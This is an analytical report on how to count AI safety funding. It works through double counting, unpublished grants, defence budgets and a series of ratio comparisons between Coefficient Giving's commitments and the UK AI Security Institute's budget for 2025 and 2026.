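Advisers often report money they have "directed", which is money a donor gave on their recommendation. This fairly measures an adviser's influence, but the donor can report the same money as its own giving. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1bn to all causes in 2025, including over $200m from donors other than Good Ventures. It did not say how much of the $200m went to AI safety. If those other donors' share of AI safety funding matched their share of the total, they supplied about $70m of its $351m for AI safety. If any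 of them also published their own totals, adding those to Coefficient Giving's figure would count some money twice.

Longview Philanthropy works mainly as an adviser, so the same caution applies to the $60m it directed in 2025. Suppose a donor takes Longview's advice and gives $10m to a Coefficient Giving fund, which grants it all to a nonprofit. The donor, Longview and Coefficient Giving could each report $10m, although the nonprofit received only $10m.

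### Counting each sum once

Someone compiling spending totals can avoid double counting by recording all the money at its original source or all of it where it was finally spent, because mixing the two methods can count the same money twice.

Suppose a foundation gives £3m directly to a laboratory and £4m to a government institute's pooled fund. The institute adds £6m of public money and grants the whole £10m to the same laboratory. The laboratory spends £12m of its £13m during the year and keeps £1m for the next.

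| Invented example | Published figure | Original source | Final spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | £7m | £7m | – |
| Government institute | £10m | £6m | – |
| Laboratory | £12m | – | £12m |
| Total | £29m | £13m | £12m |

Adding all the published figures gives more than twice the actual total. Leaving out the laboratory reduces the error, but the government then appears to pay £10m to the foundation's £7m, when the foundation actually pays more.

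A compiler can find a funder's own contribution by taking the total the funder gave and subtracting what it received from other funders. This is the right method for judging who pays for the field. Final spending is a better measure of how much work took place, and calculating it requires only the laboratory's accounts. The two totals differ by £1m, which the laboratory has not yet spent.

The first method doesn't fully work for the Alignment Project because most partners have not published their shares. A compiler could instead give the project its own line, marked as mixed public and private money, and subtract any contribution that also appears elsewhere. If OpenAI's grant already has an entry, the project's line should be £21.4m. AISI's share would still overlap with AISI's budget, so the table would need a note saying that this overlap is at most £21m.

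### Grants that donors do not publish

Some grants, such as Coefficient Giving's $160m for Resolution, have been missing from public lists because the donor had not added them yet. Others may never appear, because a donor wants to stay anonymous or a recipient does sensitive security work. Both gaps make philanthropic spending look smaller than it is.

When a donor publishes both a total and a list of grants, the difference gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the list, but only if both have the same scope. Coefficient Giving's total and lists differ in scope. For 2025, the lists for its two funds add up to $409m, more than its published total of $351m.

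The donor directed roughly $1bn to all causes in 2025. Subtracting the $409m leaves about $600m, so its unlisted AI safety grants could not have been much larger than that. This limit is far too loose to be useful, because most of the $600m went to other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

Money from individual donors who publish nothing may still appear in the accounts of the organisations they fund. Most sizeable American nonprofits file public tax returns that show their total contributions, usually without naming the donors. If a safety nonprofit reported $12m in contributions and funders' lists showed $9m in grants to it for the same year, up to $3m could have come from unpublished donations, though differences in timing could also explain the gap.

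This is a good reason to count final spending when many grants are private. But the returns often come out a year or more after the money was spent, and they don't cover grants to individuals or most foreign organisations.

### Defence and intelligence budgets

Governments also leave spending out of their public figures. In 2019 the US government published its first total for federal AI research, a request of just under $1bn for the 2020 fiscal year. The total excluded defence and intelligence. The Department of Defense's unclassified request for AI for the same year was about $0.9bn, so including it would have nearly doubled the figure, even without classified work.

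The same proportion can't be applied to AI safety. Much defence spending on AI pays for new military abilities, and only some goes to making systems reliable or testing them for dangerous behaviour. Even with full access to the budgets, someone compiling the figures would have to decide whether checking that a military drone follows orders counts as AI safety.

Published programmes give a minimum for public spending on this kind of work. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22m, and the American defence agency DARPA openly helps to run the AI Forge research programme. The maximum is much less informative, because Britain's intelligence agencies share a budget of several billion pounds a year and there is no public figure for how much of it goes to AI.

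Leaving out secret spending makes the public total too small. This could matter a great deal in a comparison of how much governments and donors spend on AI safety overall. It barely affects an estimate of who funds independent researchers, because classified work inside an intelligence agency does little to reduce their dependence on Coefficient Giving. A compiler can't assume that secret budgets and unpublished grants cancel out, since the size of each is unknown.

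## One comparison worked under each way of counting

AISI's budget for the financial year 2025–26 was £66m, or about $88m. Coefficient Giving committed $351m in calendar 2025, about four times as much. Changing one accounting choice at a time shows how much of that gap comes from the way of counting. Each result is the ratio of Coefficient Giving's figure to AISI's.

The conversion uses $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120m as $161m in October 2026. An official average for 2025–26 would suit money spent across that year better, but it would change the result little, because the ratio is 4.3 at $1.25 to the pound and 3.8 at $1.40.

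### AISI's actual spending and the two calendars

Before the year ended, DSIT raised AISI's research budget from £66m to £69.0m in the memorandum on its Supplementary Estimate, which lowers the ratio to 3.8. The new figure is still a budget, and DSIT notes that its research table is not a firm spending commitment.

AISI's actual spending is unknown, but other underspends suggest a range. DSIT underspent its main capital budget, which includes AISI's money, by 1 per cent in 2025–26, while the research agency ARIA underspent by 17 per cent. Applying those two rates to £69m gives spending of £57m to £68m and a ratio between 3.8 and 4.6.

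The two years also have only nine months in common. Converting the donor's figure to the British financial year means taking three-quarters of the $351m and adding its commitments for January to March 2026, which it has not published separately. Estimating those at a quarter of the $1bn it expects for 2026 would bring the total to $513m and the ratio to 5.8. That is probably too high, because August alone accounted for $352m of the $1bn. If the rest were spread evenly over the other eleven months, the total would be about $440m and the ratio 5.0.

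AISI's spending can't be converted to the calendar year, because that would require a quarter of its spending for 2024–25, and DSIT shows no research spending by AISI in that year. DSIT says AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", although ministers had launched it in November 2023. The institute was testing models in 2024–25, so its costs were presumably recorded under another heading, and the table makes its spending appear to grow from zero.

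### Announced totals

The government's main announcement for AISI in 2025–26 was the £240m ($322m) Spending Review settlement. The ratio of the donor's $351m to that figure is 1.1. DSIT later published the £240m in the same table as the £66m. A compiler who added the two would get £306m ($410m), which would lower the ratio to 0.9 and put AISI slightly ahead.

This is a fair comparison of commitments, since both sides record several years' money at once. It is a poor guide to annual funding because the £240m has to last four years, which is probably longer than most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

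### External grants and pooled money

Neither body has published how much it paid out in grants during its year, so a ratio of payments cannot be computed, but the amounts they promised can be roughly compared.

AISI had two grant programmes with published totals. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced a £5m fund on 5 March 2025, less than four weeks before the end of the 2024–25 financial year, and said AISI would name the successful projects within 12 weeks. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for contract opportunities, gave a closing date of 1 August. AISI therefore probably made most of the awards in the following financial year, 2025–26. The other programme is the Alignment Project, the pooled fund that had reached £27m by February 2026.

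If AISI supplied all the money in both programmes, its grants would come to £32m, or $43m, and the ratio would be 8.2. If its share of the Alignment Project were close to zero, only the £5m would be left and the ratio would be 52. AISI's own figure of "more than £15m" in grants gives a ratio of about 17. AISI has also funded research through a separate programme on systemic safety, so the true ratio may fall outside this range.

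OpenAI and Canada supplied at least £6.15m of the Alignment Project's money. Without that money, AISI's grants total at most £26m, and the lowest ratio rises from 8.2 to 10. The ratio rises to 13 if the project's £27m also includes £5m of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, which is unclear. Canada's description of the fund suggests that it does, but Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) lists the credits as additional to grants from the £15m budget.

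Removing pooled money does not change the plain comparison. The £66m is public money allocated by DSIT, so it should not include partners' contributions, and Coefficient Giving is not one of the project's named partners. The pool matters only if someone adds its £27m to AISI's budget, which counts AISI's own share twice and lowers the ratio to 2.8.

### Narrow technical scope

The narrow figure for the donor is the $157m that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025. AISI has published nothing equivalent, so its figure has to be a range.

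The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. A strict count might include only safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy as technical safety. If the seven areas cost the same and research took 70 per cent of the budget, those four would cost £26m. A generous count might include all seven and assume research took 90 per cent of the budget, which gives £59m. The ratio is 4.4 on the strict count and 2.0 on the generous one.

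Both shares are guesses. The technical team accounts for 45 per cent of the donor's $351m, so if 45 per cent of AISI's budget also counts as technical safety, the ratio stays at 4.0. Restricting the comparison to technical work lowers the ratio only if that work is a larger share of AISI's budget than of the donor's. Using $157m for the donor and the full £66m for AISI gives 1.8, but this compares the donor's technical research with all of AISI's work.

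### Grants spread over their terms

Coefficient Giving has not published the average length of its 2025 grants. If its grants ran for two years and were paid in equal annual instalments, it would have paid out $260m in 2025, half of its 2024 commitments plus half of its 2025 commitments, and the ratio would fall to 2.9.

Calculating payments for three-year grants also requires a figure for 2023. With McAleese's estimate of $46m, payments in 2025 would be $188m and the ratio 2.1. His scope was narrower than the donor's, so $188m is probably too low. If the donor committed as much in 2023 as in 2024, payments would be $229m and the ratio 2.6.

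### Computing power and all resources used

AISI's share of the Isambard-AI supercomputer is unpublished. At the machine's own cost, a 1 per cent share would be worth £0.6m a year, giving a ratio of 3.9, and a 20 per cent share would be worth £12m, giving a ratio of 3.4. At an assumed commercial price of £2.50 per GPU hour, the 20 per cent share would be worth £24m and the ratio would fall to 2.9. The donor's side needs no similar addition, because its grants already cover the computing that its grantees buy.

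Adding the full £1.5bn cost of the shared machines, instead of AISI's share for one year, would make the institute's spending look six times as large as the donor's.

If we count all resources used in the year, including a 10 per cent share of Isambard-AI, AISI's total is £72m, or $96m. The donor paid out $260m, so the ratio is 2.7. AISI's budget also pays for the people who choose its grants, so there is a case for adding the donor's own staff. Manifund estimates that there are 75 of them, and adding their rough cost of $22.5m would raise the ratio to 2.9.

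### The results side by side

| Choice | AISI, 2025–26 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Source of the inputs | Adjustment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | £66m ($88m) | $351m | DSIT; Coefficient Giving | Currency only | 4.0 |
| Announced totals | £240m ($322m) | $351m | DSIT; Coefficient Giving | Four-year settlement counted whole | 1.1 |
| External grants, paid | No figure | No figure | – | – | Cannot be computed |
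| External grants, promised | £5m–£32m ($7m–$43m) | $351m | UK government; UK AISI; Coefficient Giving | In-house spending removed | 8.2–52 |
| Pooled money removed from the £32m | £21m–£26m ($28m–$35m) | $351m | As above, with OpenAI and the Government of Canada | Known partners' money taken out | 10–13 |
| Narrow scope | £26m–£59m ($35m–$80m) | $157m | AI Security Institute; Coefficient Giving | 40 to 90 per cent of AISI's budget assumed | 2.0–4.4 |
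| Grants spread over their terms | £66m ($88m) | $188m–$260m | DSIT; Coefficient Giving; McAleese | Terms of two or three years assumed | 2.1–2.9 |
| Computing added | £67m–£90m ($89m–$121m) | $351m | DSIT; TechFinitive; Coefficient Giving | 1 to 20 per cent of Isambard-AI assumed | 2.9–3.9 |
| All resources used | £72m ($96m) | $260m | As for the two rows above | Two-year grants and 10 per cent of Isambard-AI assumed | 2.7 |

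### The choices ranked by their effect

The last column below gives the largest change each choice can make to the plain ratio of 4.0. For example, "÷ 2.0" means the choice can halve the ratio.

| Choice | Ratio after the change | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only external grants | 8.2–52 | × 13 |
| Counting announced totals | 0.9–1.1 | ÷ 4.6 |
| Using a narrow scope | 2.0–4.4 | ÷ 2.0 |
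| Spreading grants over their terms | 2.1–2.9 | ÷ 1.9 |
| Matching the 12 months | 5.0–5.8 | × 1.5 |
| Adding computing power | 2.9–3.9 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Using the revised budget or estimated spending | 3.8–4.6 | × 1.2 |
| Changing the exchange rate | 3.8–4.3 | × 1.1 |
| Removing pooled money | 4.0 | None |

The top two places are uncertain because, with AISI's own figure of £15m, counting only grants multiplies the ratio by about 4.4. This effect is roughly as large as that of counting announced totals, but in the opposite direction. The effects of scope and grant length are also too close to rank, since both ranges depend on assumptions.

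Whether to count AISI's staff and whether to count several years at once clearly matter more than the other choices. Each can change the ratio by a factor of four or more. The exchange rate and the exact outturn matter far less. Computing power also has a modest effect, unless someone adds the whole £1.5bn.

### How £415m reverses the order

The British government's AI security package of October 2026 is worth about $556m. Coefficient Giving's $351m for 2025 is about 0.6 times that amount, so the government appears to spend more than one and a half times as much as the donor.

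The main fault is that HM Treasury did not say how many years the £415m covers. The government would have to spend all of it within about 19 months to match the donor's $351m a year. Over four years it would come to $139m a year, and the donor would again be ahead, spending 2.5 times as much.

The comparison also compares a package from late 2026 with Coefficient Giving's total from 2025. The $1bn that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is 1.8 times the package, even if the whole £415m is counted in one year.

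The scope also differs, because most of the package is for biosecurity and cyber defence. Adding the donor's $65m of biosecurity grants for 2025 makes the comparison fairer, but the donor's total of $416m is still smaller than the package. Counting only AISI's £120m ($161m) of the package puts the donor ahead again. Its 2025 total without the biosecurity grants is then 2.2 times as large, even with the whole £120m counted in a single year.

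### The same test with 2026 figures

Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in his March 2026 annual letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by late summer the donor was on course to commit nearly three times its 2025 total. Any growth at AISI is harder to date because it depends on how soon the extra £120m arrives. DSIT had planned £60m for 2026–27, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations".

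| Choice | AISI, 2026–27 | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £120m spread over four years | £90m ($121m) | $1,000m | 8.3 |
| None of the £120m before April 2027 | £60m ($80m) | $1,000m | 12.4 |
| All of the £120m before April 2027 | £180m ($241m) | $1,000m | 4.1 |
| Announced total | £120m ($161m) | $1,000m | 6.2 |
| Grants spread over two or three years | £90m ($121m) | $506m–$676m | 4.2–5.6 |
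| Computing added | £91m–£114m ($121m–$153m) | $1,000m | 6.5–8.2 |
| Narrow scope | No figure | No figure | Cannot be computed |
| External grants only | No figure | $1,000m | Cannot be computed |

Coefficient Giving is ahead in every row that has a ratio, and usually by more than in 2025. Its lead does not depend on the $1bn forecast, because the $352m it committed in August alone is larger than AISI's budget for the year, even if AISI gets the whole £120m before April.

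The ranking of choices only partly holds. Starting from 8.3, spreading the donor's grants over three years still halves the ratio. But using announced totals drops from second place to near the bottom. It changes the ratio by a factor of only 1.3, because the £120m is only a third larger than the £90m a year used here, while the £240m announced in 2025 was nearly four times AISI's annual budget. The timing of the £120m is now one of the largest uncertainties, since it alone can halve the ratio or raise it by about half.

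Counting only grants probably still has the largest effect. AISI thought a second round of the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026, so its new grants may be small in a year when the donor's grants are about to triple.

### Which conclusions hold

Coefficient Giving provided more money for outside organisations than AISI did in 2025. Even on assumptions that favour AISI, which spread Coefficient Giving's grants over three years and credit AISI with all £32m of its two programmes, Coefficient Giving provided 4.4 times as much.

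The donor's support for the field was also larger than AISI's resources for the year, counting everything each pays for. The ratio is still 1.5 if we assume three-year grants for the donor and, for AISI, the revised £69m budget plus £24m for computing. All three assumptions favour AISI, so the true ratio is probably higher.

The claim that the donor is four times as large is much weaker. It depends on counting the donor's multi-year grants in full in the year they were promised, while counting AISI's money one year at a time. If the grants last two or three years, the donor paid for between two and three times as much as AISI.

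The published figures don't show which of the two paid for more technical safety research in 2025. No single choice in the table puts AISI ahead, but a combination can. The technical team's commitments rose from $46m to $157m in a year, so if its grants ran for two years, it would have paid out only about $102m in 2025. That is 2.9 times the strict figure of £26m for AISI, but 0.9 times the generous figure of £59m plus £24m of computing. Settling the question would require knowing how long the team's grants run, how AISI's budget breaks down and how many GPU hours AISI used.

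Which of them promised more in 2025 is also unclear, because it depends on whether the £66m and the £240m count as announcements from the same year. In 2026 the donor is clearly ahead on promises too. The £415m puts the government ahead only if a compiler counts all of it in one year and compares it with the donor's total for the year before.
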